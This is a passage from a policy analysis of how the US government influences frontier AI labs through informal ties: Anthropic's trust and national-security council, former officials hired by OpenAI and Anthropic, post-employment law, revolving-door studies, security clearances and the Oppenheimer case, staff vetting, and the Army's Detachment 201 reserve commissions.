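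A trustee would have to go through several steps to turn an opinion into a company decision. Suppose Fontaine wanted Anthropic to give the Pentagon something the company's managers had refused. If the trustees decide by simple majority, he would first have to persuade two of the other three to elect directors who might agree, or to remove directors who didn't. The new directors would then have to vote for the proposal, although they owe their duties to the company and not to Fontaine. The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, so if the other three directors were opposed, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote in favor.

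In early October 2026, the directors elected by Anthropic's trust could not have outvoted the company's founders without winning over a director elected by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, counted six sitting directors. Shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, while the trust had elected Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan and (inferred by elimination) Chris Liddell. The trust's fourth seat was vacant. If the two groups had split three to three, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could normally have broken the tie.

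The trust also receives advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and its trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions. Fontaine may therefore hear about an important plan early enough to object. But he would hear about it as a trustee, and the government won't learn of it unless Anthropic decides to tell it.

The founders gained more power when Anthropic listed its shares in November. A special share gives them 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. It looks even less like a national-security body, since two of the four trustees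 came from global health and central banking.

Liddell served in the first Trump White House, and Anthropic cited his experience of technology, public service and governance when it made him a director. He holds one of the two seats on the board's safety and risk committee, and Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, holds the other, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Liddell may strongly influence the committee's advice, but its authority comes from Anthropic's board and governing documents, and his time in the White House doesn't add to it.

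Cuéllar's later career shows how much a former official's position matters. In August 2026 he left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He kept his knowledge and contacts, and probably spends more time on the company's relations with governments. But he used to help choose the directors who supervise the chief executive, and he now works under that chief executive.

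### Anthropic's advisory council

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced an eleven-member National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, which is the largest group of former officials at any lab but may also be one of the weakest. Its members included Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator who served on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator who chaired the subcommittee that oversees about $800 billion in defense and intelligence spending. David Cohen had been deputy director of the CIA, Patrick Shanahan acting secretary of defense, and Dave Luber the NSA's director of cybersecurity. Lisa Gordon-Hagerty ran the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons under Trump, and Jill Hruby ran it under Biden. Fontaine joined both the council and the trust.

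Anthropic gave the council three main tasks: to help find valuable uses of AI in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis, deepen the company's partnerships with government, and support industry standards for responsible national-security work. In its announcement, Anthropic gave the council no power to approve or block anything and didn't say whether members would be paid.

Most of this work helps Anthropic serve the government as a customer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* interpreted the council as a way for the company to secure its place in a rich market. That seems right, but the council can still be useful to the state. Someone who has run a nuclear agency can tell engineers which products would help its staff, so the agency may get better ones. Anthropic was already working with the Energy Department's nuclear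 experts to check whether its models could reveal sensitive information about weapons, and a council member might make such a project easier to arrange.

The members also have other loyalties. When Anthropic appointed Shanahan, he was chief executive of Spirit AeroSystems, which makes aircraft parts, and sat on the board of Leidos, a large defense contractor. Blunt was on the board of Nightwing, a cybersecurity company. Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken were serving on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. An adviser with so many roles can bring Anthropic a wide range of contacts but is hard to see as the government's representative there.

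The members came from both parties, but according to Anthropic's published biographies, none had been a political appointee in the second Trump administration. That gap did Anthropic little harm while it was selling a service the Pentagon wanted. It mattered more once Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over military uses of the company's models, because Anthropic's best-connected advisers had mostly served people who were no longer in power.

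OpenAI has used advisers for narrower purposes. In 2024 it said its new safety committee would consult two former cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin. An expert advising a committee on protecting model weights may well have more effect than a former senator on a large council, because the committee has a specific decision to make and knows it lacks the expertise.

### Security staff and policy staff

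Labs also hire former officials for staff jobs. In August 2025, OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. According to Constantin's summary, the Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic had hired people from the US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching for threats among its own staff.

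Former intelligence officers are useful to the labs because they know how foreign services recruit people, which most software engineers do not. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and that hostile governments or competitors might pressure employees after they joined. OpenAI has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices and separated its public meeting rooms from its private ones. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building that houses its superintelligence lab.

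These hires probably give the government more of what it wants than the advisory council does, because a competent security chief works every day on protecting the weights, at the company's expense. But they don't give the government any influence. If OpenAI decided that a security measure was too expensive or slowed its researchers too much, its managers could overrule Mahairas just as they could overrule a security chief who had never worked for the FBI.

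Other former officials help a lab deal with government policy. Dean Ball, a former senior adviser on AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Axios in June 2026 that he would lead a new OpenAI team, Strategic Futures. According to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), he would work on the company's frontier AI policies and internal governance. He had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy but had also publicly criticized the government and the industry.

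Someone like Ball can explain to OpenAI what worries officials, which may lead the company to address a real problem before the government intervenes. He can also explain which arguments persuade officials, and so help the company get its way. An outside observer would have trouble telling which kind of advice predominates.

### Driscoll's move from the Army to OpenAI

The most senior of these recruits was Dan Driscoll, who stepped down as Secretary of the Army in September 2026. On November 2, OpenAI named him senior counselor for national security modernization, a new position. He would advise on how AI could strengthen national security and cybersecurity, with particular attention to American allies, and help OpenAI's teams understand what security institutions need.

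As Army secretary, Driscoll favored changes that suit a company like OpenAI. He promoted cheap battlefield drones, reduced red tape for the contractors that develop them, and pushed for commercial software instead of custom-built military systems (Rogelberg 2026, *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). The Army also began to commission technology executives as reserve officers while he ran it. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, called Driscoll's hiring part of a trend of recruiting senior officials to strengthen OpenAI's relationship and business with the government, and warned of possible conflicts of interest.

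There is no public evidence that Driscoll favored commercial software to get a job. He may have believed, as many defense reformers do, that the Army's custom-built systems were slow and expensive. His public record would look the same either way, which is why the United States has rules about what officials may do after they leave government.

#### What the law forbids

The main rules are in section 207 of title 18 of the US Code, a criminal statute. It restricts contact with the government on someone else's behalf, and contains several separate bans:

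- Former officials may never try to influence the government on a specific matter between named parties, such as a contract or lawsuit, if they worked on it personally and substantially.
- For two years, they may not do so on specific matters that were pending under their official responsibility during their last year in office, even if they did no work on them.
- For one year, senior officials may not contact their former department to seek official action on any matter. For cabinet secretaries and a few others the period is two years, and the ban covers top officials in other departments too.
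- For one year, senior officials may not represent a foreign government before American officials, or help it influence their decisions.

The one-year ban applies to Driscoll because the Army Secretary ranks below the cabinet secretaries. It should bar him from asking the Army to buy an OpenAI product until about September 2027. The ban also covers four-star generals, and Nakasone was still within that year when he joined OpenAI's board. A separate 2017 law bars three- and four-star officers from lobbying the Defense Department for two years after they retire.

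Section 207 doesn't stop former officials from taking a job with a company they used to deal with. They can generally also help the company behind the scenes, for example by explaining to its sales team how the Army chooses software, as long as other people contact the government. The 2017 law is somewhat stricter, because its definition of lobbying includes preparing for a lobbying contact.

The permanent ban covers particular matters between named parties, such as contracts and disputes, but not general policies. If Driscoll had negotiated an Army contract with OpenAI, he could never lobby the government about that contract. But the permanent ban wouldn't stop him from lobbying about a policy of preferring commercial software, even though the policy could be worth far more to OpenAI than any single contract.

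The ban concerning foreign governments also doesn't prevent him from working with allies on OpenAI's behalf. He could advise a European defense ministry on using AI, provided he didn't help it influence decisions in Washington. OpenAI has described a job that combines working with allies and advising the company's own staff, and the law permits most of that work from the first day.

These rules mainly protect the government from its former officials and were never meant to help it influence the companies that hire them. The one-year ban hinders the most direct form of informal tie, because during that year a former official can't go back to the old department to settle a dispute on the lab's behalf. The department may still call the former official for information, but the former official would risk criminal penalties by negotiating.

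#### Ties to people who may lose power

Driscoll's departure raises a more basic problem for the idea that former officials are a channel for state influence. News organizations reported that he had clashed with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth over promotions and the scale of the Pentagon's modernization, and he left after 18 months. OpenAI hired someone who understood the Pentagon very well but had apparently fallen out with its head.

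Driscoll's allies in the Army had also been losing their positions. General Randy George, the Army's top uniformed officer, was forced out in April 2026. General Christopher Donahue, who championed the use of drones in Ukraine, resigned in June. Driscoll can still call many officers he worked with, but some of the most powerful have lost the authority to make decisions.

Driscoll may still have influence with the administration. He went to law school with Vice President JD Vance and later advised him, and he took part in the administration's talks with Russia and Ukraine. OpenAI may be able to reach parts of the White House through him even if Hegseth won't talk to him. But if Vance and Hegseth wanted different things from OpenAI, Driscoll's advice would probably reflect only one side.

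Nakasone's contacts have also become dated. President Trump dismissed his successor at the NSA, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025, and the agency's leadership has changed since. Nakasone led the agency under both Trump and Biden, which should make him acceptable to people in both parties, and his knowledge of how to protect secrets will last longer than his contacts.

A lab can compensate by hiring former officials from several factions and replacing them as governments change. This is a sensible precaution for the lab, but it does much less for the state, because the lab decides whom to hire and can turn to whichever former official gives the advice it prefers.

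### Which way the influence runs

The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and the companies that government buys from or regulates. Social scientists have studied it mostly in older industries. It is very common in defense. In *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 1,718 former senior and acquisition officials of the Defense Department working for 14 large contractors in 2019, an average of about 123 per company. The count can't show whether the officials took the Pentagon's priorities to the contractors or helped the contractors win over the Pentagon.

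In *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and the Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (2013), Goldman, Rocholl and So classified large American companies by whether their directors had connections to the Republicans or the Democrats, then examined their government contracts after the Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994. Companies with Republican connections received significantly more contracts afterward, while those with Democratic connections received fewer. The election changed how useful the directors were without changing what the companies made, so the result is hard to explain by better companies attracting better-connected directors.

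This supports the idea that a tie's value depends on who holds power, and gives a lab a commercial reason to want advisers from both parties, as Anthropic did. It also suggests that companies often influence the state through these ties. The connected companies got more public money, and there is no sign in the result that they gave the government more control in return.

Investors seem to expect companies to benefit from ties to government officials. *The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2014) examined how share prices responded when people with ties to a company were appointed to senior Defense Department positions, using Senate-confirmed appointees from six administrations. The company's shares rose more than the market's movement would predict, and the effect was larger for top positions and for announcements that investors hadn't anticipated. Close competitors' shares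 showed no such effect. Share prices also rose when companies hired former officials.

Share prices measure what investors believe, and investors could welcome a former official's appointment for different reasons. The official might win the company undeserved contracts, or might help it make something the military needs. Both would raise profits, but only the first would mean the company had corrupted the government's judgment.

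Tabakovic and Wollmann found clearer evidence of harm in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), a study of examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, who decide whether inventions deserve patents. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient toward other firms that might have hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. Later inventors cited the additional patents less, which suggests that these patents were of lower quality.

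This matters for AI because the influence came before anyone changed jobs. Section 207 governs what people do after they leave government, so it can't undo a decision an official made while hoping for an offer. Another law bars officials from working on matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating a job, but an official can be lenient long before negotiations begin. Commerce Department staff who test models may be in this position, since the labs they evaluate are among the most attractive employers in their field. Favoritism would also be harder to detect in their decisions than in patent decisions, which are easier to compare, because there are few frontier labs and each new model is different.

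The best evidence for influence in the other direction comes from banking. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examines American financial firms that hired people from the agencies that supervised them. Measures of the firms' risk fell in the quarter after such a hire. Shive and Forster consider this more consistent with firms hiring former regulators for their expertise than with firms rewarding them for past favors.

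If labs behave like these firms, a former security official could make them noticeably more careful, and the government would benefit without giving an order. Still, a bank may hire a former regulator because it has already decided to take fewer risks, in which case the hire didn't cause the change. Banks also have a reason to follow a former regulator's advice that labs mostly lack, because serving regulators can examine a bank's books and punish it. No agency has comparable powers over most of what a frontier lab does.

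The defense studies need a different adjustment. A traditional contractor depends on the Pentagon because few other customers want fighter jets, while frontier labs earn most of their money elsewhere. Anthropic's 2025 agreement to develop AI for the Defense Department was worth $200 million in total, or about 1.2% of the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz puts at $16.8 billion. A former acting secretary of defense who warns a weapons manufacturer that the Pentagon is unhappy is describing a threat to its survival. The same warning to Anthropic concerns a small part of its business, unless the government is prepared to use some power other than its spending.

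## Security clearances for lab staff

The government decides which of a lab's employees get a security clearance and at what level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret), and it can take a clearance away. It doesn't choose which former officials a lab hires, so clearances seem to be the informal tie that gives it the most leverage over a lab. But that leverage applies to the employee rather than the company, and it mostly affects work that the government itself wants done.

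### How an employee gets a clearance

The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) sets the rules for companies that handle classified information. Researchers can't apply for clearances on their own. A government agency or cleared company that needs a lab for classified work must first sponsor the lab. The lab may then request clearances for the employees who need them for that work, but must keep the number to a minimum. The rules expressly forbid building up a "cache of cleared employees" in case they become useful.

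Suppose a lab wins a contract to adapt its model for a defense agency and picks an engineer for the job. The engineer fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about past addresses and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record. The lab's security officer checks that the form is complete but may not share its contents within the company or use them for any other purpose. The government therefore learns much about the engineer that the employer doesn't.

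Investigators then check official records and may interview people about any concerns. A Top Secret clearance requires a more thorough investigation than a Secret one, and some agencies also require a polygraph.

An adjudicator decides the case under the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as SEAD 4. It lists thirteen areas of concern, including allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, finances, drug use and the handling of protected information. The adjudicator must weigh the engineer's whole life, good and bad, but can refuse a clearance over a single serious concern, and any doubt counts against the engineer. Under foreign influence, for example, a brother abroad is a concern if the government there could use him to put pressure on the engineer. The adjudicator may set that concern aside if the engineer's ties to the United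 States are deep enough.

Before seeing any classified information, the engineer must also sign a nondisclosure agreement. The agreement is with the government, not the lab, and lasts for life unless the government releases the engineer from it. Even then, the engineer may see a piece of classified information only if they need it for their own task, a rule known as "need-to-know". An engineer who helps one office defend its networks, for example, has no right to learn how another office uses the same model to choose targets.

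The checks continue for as long as the clearance lasts. Automated searches look for new problems such as arrests or debts, and the lab must report anything it learns that casts doubt on a cleared employee's character or ability to keep secrets. If the government suspends or revokes the clearance, the lab must cut off the employee's access immediately. The employee can usually get an explanation and file an appeal, but it normally stays within the executive branch.

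### What the company has to accept

An engineer cannot use an individual clearance unless the lab has a facility clearance, which is the equivalent for a company. The lab must have a senior manager in charge of the cleared operation, a security officer and an official responsible for insider threats, although one person can hold more than one of these posts. All of them need clearances and must normally be US citizens.

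The government also looks at everyone else who could influence the company's management, such as directors and majority shareholders. It can require them to get clearances or let the board formally exclude them from classified information. The board's resolution, whose wording comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.7 Procedures*, must affirm that the excluded person will not have access and is not in a position to "adversely affect" the company's policies or practices on classified contracts.

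Exclusion is convenient for a lab whose directors include foreigners or people who do not want to answer the questionnaire. A lab may also be able to put its classified work in a subsidiary, since the government assesses parent and subsidiary separately and decides whether the parent needs a clearance too. In either case, the government's conditions affect less of the company, but the people running the rest know less about the cleared work.

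Government inspectors regularly review cleared companies, sometimes without warning, and can interview employees in private. They check whether the company is protecting classified information, so a lab could pass every inspection and still refuse to build something the Pentagon wanted.

The government has much more power over a company's governance when foreigners own part of it. The company must disclose foreign interests and report important changes. The government then asks whether a foreign owner could gain access to secrets or interfere with classified contracts, and chooses a remedy that fits the owner's power:

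| Foreign owner's position | Possible remedy | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Owns shares but has no right to a board seat | Board resolution | Directors certify each year that the owner can't get at classified information |
| Has a right to a board seat but not control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
| Controls the company | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a minority voice on the board; access to the most sensitive secrets may need a separate government finding |
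| Controls the company, and stronger separation is necessary | Voting trust or proxy agreement | Cleared US citizens whom the government has approved join the board and vote the owner's shares |

If a foreign investment fund owned 3% of a lab and had no right to a board seat, a board resolution might well be enough. When the foreign stake is large, the government can approve the people who will vote those shares. No agency has comparable power over Nakasone's seat on OpenAI's board. But even these people don't take orders from the government. Their role is to vote in place of the foreign owner and keep the owner away from secrets.

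Clearances are a form of formal control because the government can enforce their conditions. For example, if a company won't deal with a foreign-ownership problem, the government can invalidate its clearance. The company then can't win new classified contracts, though it may continue existing ones if the agency concerned agrees. If the government revokes the clearance, the company must return or dispose of all its classified material. However, a lab can avoid these conditions by giving up classified work, and it can still sell its models to everyone else.

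### The government's discretion and its limits

The leading case on clearances is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan worked as a laborer at a base in Washington State that maintained Trident nuclear submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because of convictions for assault and for illegally possessing a gun, two earlier convictions he hadn't disclosed, and past drinking problems. Every job at the base required a clearance, so he lost his job.

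Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissals. The Court ruled that the board could not review the substance of the Navy's judgment about whether to trust him. It reasoned that granting a clearance means predicting what someone might do under pressure, and that an outside body lacks the expertise to second-guess that prediction. An agency can refuse a clearance to someone who has done nothing wrong, for instance because they have close relatives in a hostile country, which is a serious possibility for a researcher with parents in China.

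*Egan* leaves some questions about clearances open. According to Fisher's *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (2009), officials often cite the case as proof of broad and even unchecked presidential power, although it began as a question about what Congress had intended in a statute. The Court left room for Congress to provide otherwise. The law is also less clear when an agency withdraws a clearance for an unconstitutional reason, such as discrimination. *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes this as a recurring source of confusion.

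A case outside AI shows how a president can use this discretion against a company. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. He also told them to suspend the clearances of staff at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs worked. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week after the order.

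Krebs lost his job because of the order, but it barely affected what the company could sell. A frontier lab would probably be in a similar position, since most of its customers don't need its engineers to have clearances. The government, however, would lose those engineers' help with its own classified work, and people who understand frontier models well are hard to replace.

### The Oppenheimer case

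The best-known use of this power was against J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the Los Alamos laboratory when it built the first atomic bombs. By 1953 he directed the Institute for Advanced Study, a private research institute in Princeton, and was a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the nuclear program. His position was roughly that of a cleared expert at an AI lab today, with a private employer and considerable informal influence in Washington.

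The Atomic Energy Commission suspended J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953 over 24 allegations, according to Physics Today. They concerned his past associations with Communists, his lack of candor with investigators and his opposition to building the hydrogen bomb. After a hearing, a three-member board voted two to one to recommend that he lose his clearance. On June 29, 1954, the commission agreed by a vote of four to one.

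Oppenheimer's contract was due to expire the next day, so the AEC could have let it lapse. Zuckert (1954), in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, explains why one of the commissioners in the majority rejected this option. The AEC had hardly used Oppenheimer as a consultant since 1952, but other agencies still relied on his clearance when they sought his advice. Los Alamos was still sending him its most sensitive reports, and a government science committee had just written that it would need his advice in the coming months. The commission could end all of this at once by revoking his clearance.

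The power to deny a clearance is therefore strong when the government wants to stop listening to someone, and it is easy to abuse. Zuckert wrote that the evidence did not justify an accusation of disloyalty and that Oppenheimer's views on the hydrogen bomb had not influenced his decision, yet he thought it proper to include those views in the charges. Henry Smyth, the commissioner who dissented, found no indication in nearly eleven years of surveillance that Oppenheimer had ever given away a secret. An expert who read the decision could reasonably have concluded that giving unwelcome advice was dangerous.

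The AEC had no such power over Oppenheimer's private job. The American Physical Society's history *June 29, 1954* records that the Institute for Advanced Study unanimously re-elected him as director in October 1954, even though its board included at least one of the commissioners who had voted against him. President Johnson gave him the AEC's Enrico Fermi Award in 1963. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision because the AEC had broken its own rules in reaching it.

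Losing a clearance would hurt a researcher at a frontier lab less than it hurt Oppenheimer. The government kept almost all nuclear-weapons research secret, so without a clearance he could no longer work on the subject that had made him influential. Most frontier AI research is a company's trade secret rather than a government secret, so the researcher could go back to training the lab's next model.

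That would change if the government classified frontier research itself. Researchers would then need a clearance to work in the field, and officials could decide who built the most capable models without owning any of the labs. But this power would come from the decision to classify the research, which is a drastic form of formal control.

### Cleared staff as the company's safeguard

Clearances have so far been a way for the government to check on a company's employees, but OpenAI also wants to use cleared employees to check on the government. In February 2026 it agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, on terms that rule out uses such as domestic surveillance. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists cleared staff among the protections for these limits. Cleared engineers will help the government use the models, and cleared safety and alignment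 researchers will be "in the loop".

According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026), OpenAI said the arrangement was one of the ways it had gone beyond other developers' written usage policies. Some people with military experience doubted the written part of the agreement. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he had no confidence in the language and didn't believe some of it. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he is not neutral. But if he is right about the contract, OpenAI's limits depend even more on the people who monitor the Pentagon's use of the models.

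How much those people can see is uncertain. "In the loop" might mean that a researcher reviews every sensitive use, looks at a sample, or just answers questions when something goes wrong. OpenAI's published account omits how many staff are involved and which records they can read. Need-to-know rules also limit them. A researcher might see that the model is summarizing a list of names without learning who the people are or why the military is interested in them, so a harmless use could look the same as a forbidden one.

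Cleared lab staff may also have little power to stop what they see. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the filters and other technical controls around the model, and that it can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. A researcher who spots a problem could propose a new filter or ask managers to consider ending the contract, but neither would necessarily stop an operation already under way.

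Government policy has since moved against any such power. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that military and intelligence personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum doesn't name OpenAI, but if the Pentagon applied it strictly, OpenAI would have trouble adding a filter that blocked something officials wanted to do. Its cleared researchers could still object, much as a former general on a lab's board could.

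A more basic weakness of using cleared staff as a safeguard is that the Pentagon can withdraw the clearance of anyone who is watching it. After *Egan*, that person would have little hope of getting a court to reconsider the decision on its merits. Officials may never do this to a troublesome researcher, but a company that wants an independent check on its customer shouldn't rely entirely on people whose access the customer can revoke.

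### A misuse that the board can't hear about

Suppose a cleared OpenAI researcher discovers that a Pentagon office is using the model to track individual Americans through location data it has bought. OpenAI added language to the agreement in March 2026 that forbids this. But the program is classified, so the researcher would risk prosecution by telling the whole company or a journalist.

The researcher can tell a cleared supervisor who works on the same contract. The news should also reach the senior manager in charge of the cleared operation, because the rules require that manager to stay fully informed about the operation. In a small lab, this might be the chief executive. If a subsidiary does the classified work, it might be someone most of the lab's researchers have never met.

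Informing the directors is harder. If the board has formally excluded most of its members from classified information, nobody is allowed to tell them what the researcher saw. OpenAI's safety committee could face the same restriction. Even if Nakasone has kept a clearance from his military career, he could hear the details only if he had a need to know them, and he still couldn't pass them on.

The researcher can also go to the government. Federal agencies run hotlines for reporting security problems on classified contracts, and cleared companies must tell their staff about them. The researcher can also legally complain to an inspector general, a watchdog inside a government department, and through the inspector general to the intelligence committees of Congress. An inspector general might well stop the misuse, but the government would then be handling a complaint about its own conduct, and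 OpenAI's board might never learn that its contract had failed. It is illegal for officials to classify information to hide a crime, but a researcher who decides alone that they have done so takes an enormous personal risk.

The senior manager could tell the board that OpenAI should end the contract and that the reason is secret. This would put the directors in a difficult position, because their duty of care calls for an informed decision. They might trust the manager, or they might suspect the manager is exaggerating and keep a valuable customer.

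A lab could prepare for this before it accepts classified work by getting clearances for two or three directors and giving them authority to suspend the contract. Alternatively, the board could let the cleared manager suspend it without giving reasons, and judge the manager's record over time. OpenAI's published account of its agreement mentions neither arrangement. Both arrangements would still depend on the government to grant the clearances and not revoke them, but either would let someone who knew the facts act on them.

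The same secrecy can frustrate the government. Suppose intelligence officials learn that a foreign service is waiting to steal a lab's next model, and they share the evidence with a cleared executive, hoping to delay the launch. The executive can't show the evidence to an uncleared safety committee. The committee has to take the warning on trust, so the government loses much of the persuasive power clearances were supposed to give it. If officials need the delay, they may have to declassify part of the evidence or order the lab to wait.

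### People the government can't easily clear

Many of the people who know most about frontier models aren't eligible for a security clearance because they aren't US citizens. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a finding by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The share who are ineligible is smaller, because that figure includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad. But when a lab needs a cleared expert on a particular model, the obvious choice may be a citizen of Canada or China.

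The government can grant a non-citizen limited access to classified information only if the person has rare and urgently needed skills and no suitable American is readily available. This access never covers Top Secret or intelligence information, which a researcher would probably need to help an intelligence agency or to understand a warning about foreign spies. Non-citizens can't get temporary clearance either. A lab whose best expert is a non-citizen may therefore have to send someone less qualified to a classified meeting.

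For American citizens, a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to specially protected intelligence can take from six months to more than a year. These estimates come from an Institute for Law and AI study of how the government could bring in outside AI experts during an emergency. A lab may release several new models in that time. The rules on drug use can also disqualify people or deter them from applying, especially in places like Silicon Valley where drug use is more common.

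LawAI wants agencies to make more use of temporary clearances, accept one another's clearance decisions and consider looking less far back into applicants' drug use. These changes seem sensible, but faster processing doesn't help non-citizens. It also doesn't remove the ban on caches of cleared employees, which makes it hard for a lab to prepare people for a crisis before it has a contract that requires them. LawAI's most ambitious proposal for emergencies is a reserve of experts whom the government has cleared in advance.

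### Vetting staff for access to models

The government may not need to clear most of a lab's researchers to protect its models. A clearance lets someone see government secrets, but model weights belong to the company. A lab can vet researchers, which means checking whether they are likely to steal the weights. Vetting doesn't require showing them anything classified, and a lab can do it for both citizens and foreigners.

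Vetting became more urgent in June 2026, when an export-control order led Anthropic to cut off its foreign employees from two of its models for about two weeks. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at US labs from frontier models, but dropped the idea after companies objected. A proposal in Just Security would grade vetting by access instead of imposing a ban. Each lab would check most employees only against official lists and confirm their immigration status. It would look more closely at the foreign contacts of those who use unreleased models or test models for dangerous biological or cyber skills. It would most rigorously vet the few who could copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards, using a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks adapted from the federal clearance guidelines (SEAD 4).

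This suits a lab better than clearances do, because it puts the most effort into the people who could do the most damage, whatever their nationality. It would also spare most foreign researchers an intrusive investigation. Some would still need an export license for particular work, and according to Just Security, labs may have to keep Chinese nationals out of some weapons-related tests.

Labs aren't well placed to do the most rigorous vetting by themselves. A company can ask about someone's travel and investments, but it can't search an intelligence agency's files. Under California law, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an employee must disclose the inquiry, get the employee's written permission and offer them a copy of the report. These protections are reasonable in an ordinary job, but they could let a suspected spy see the evidence against them.

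NSPM-11 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to develop security partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, or by early October 2026. These partnerships could include "assisting with personnel vetting." Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive counterintelligence information to itself and send the lab only a recommendation about whether to give an employee access.

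The lab could legally ignore such a recommendation and give the employee access. But few managers would give someone access to the weights after the government had advised against it, especially if the managers didn't know why. This voluntary service could therefore give officials more influence over who works on frontier models than clearances do, because clearances affect only classified projects.

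The employee might have less protection than someone who loses a clearance. SEAD 4 requires agencies to offer the review procedures the president has set for clearance decisions, but a private recommendation to an employer might come with no explanation or appeal. The lab also could not tell a well-founded warning about a spy from an official's dislike of a researcher's opinions. It could reduce this risk by agreeing to act on a recommendation only if an official outside the recommending agency had reviewed the evidence and the employee had been able to answer whatever part of the case the government could disclose.

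## Executives commissioned as reserve officers

A reserve commission is the only informal tie that puts someone from a company under government orders. An engineer with a security clearance can lose access to secrets but still works for the lab, and Paul Nakasone owes his duties as a director to OpenAI. The Army can give orders to the seven technology executives it has commissioned since June 2025 into Detachment 201, also called the Executive Innovation Corps, but only about their work for the Army. Few of the seven have held jobs at frontier labs while serving.

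### Seven part-time lieutenant colonels

The U.S. Army swore in the first four members of Detachment 201 on June 13, 2025. Its *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) describes them as part-time senior advisers who work on "targeted projects" while keeping their civilian careers. On June 10, 2026, Dan Driscoll, then Secretary of the Army, swore in three more. All seven joined as lieutenant colonels.

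Most officers become lieutenant colonels well into the second decade of a military career, and they typically command 300 to 1,000 soldiers, according to Task & Purpose's *Army bringing in big tech executives as lieutenant colonels*. The executives are unlikely to command anyone. The rank is fairly junior inside the Pentagon, where it is often the minimum for attending meetings, according to Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025). The Army could have made them colonels, but that would have required Senate confirmation.

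The commitment is small. Members can work remotely and must serve at least 112 hours a year, or fourteen eight-hour days, as Baker (2026) reports in *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit*. The first four had up to two weeks of partly online training instead of the usual six-week course for directly commissioned officers. The three who joined in 2026 signed eight-year Reserve contracts and must pass annual fitness tests and qualify with weapons, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026).

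The unit's connection to frontier labs was thin at the start and had become thinner a year later:

| Officer | Civilian position when commissioned | Position the Army gave in June 2026 | At a frontier lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shyam Sankar | Chief technology officer, Palantir | The same | No |
| Andrew Bosworth | Chief technology officer, Meta | The same | Yes, at both dates |
| Kevin Weil | Chief product officer, OpenAI | Former chief product officer, OpenAI | In 2025; no current post given in 2026 |
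| Bob McGrew | Adviser, Thinking Machines Lab | The same | No; formerly at OpenAI |
| Dane Knecht | Chief technology officer, Cloudflare | The same | No |
| Sam Pullara | Managing director and chief technology officer, Sutter Hill Ventures | The same | No |
| Serkan Piantino | Former vice president of products, Reddit | The same | No; co-founded Facebook AI Research |

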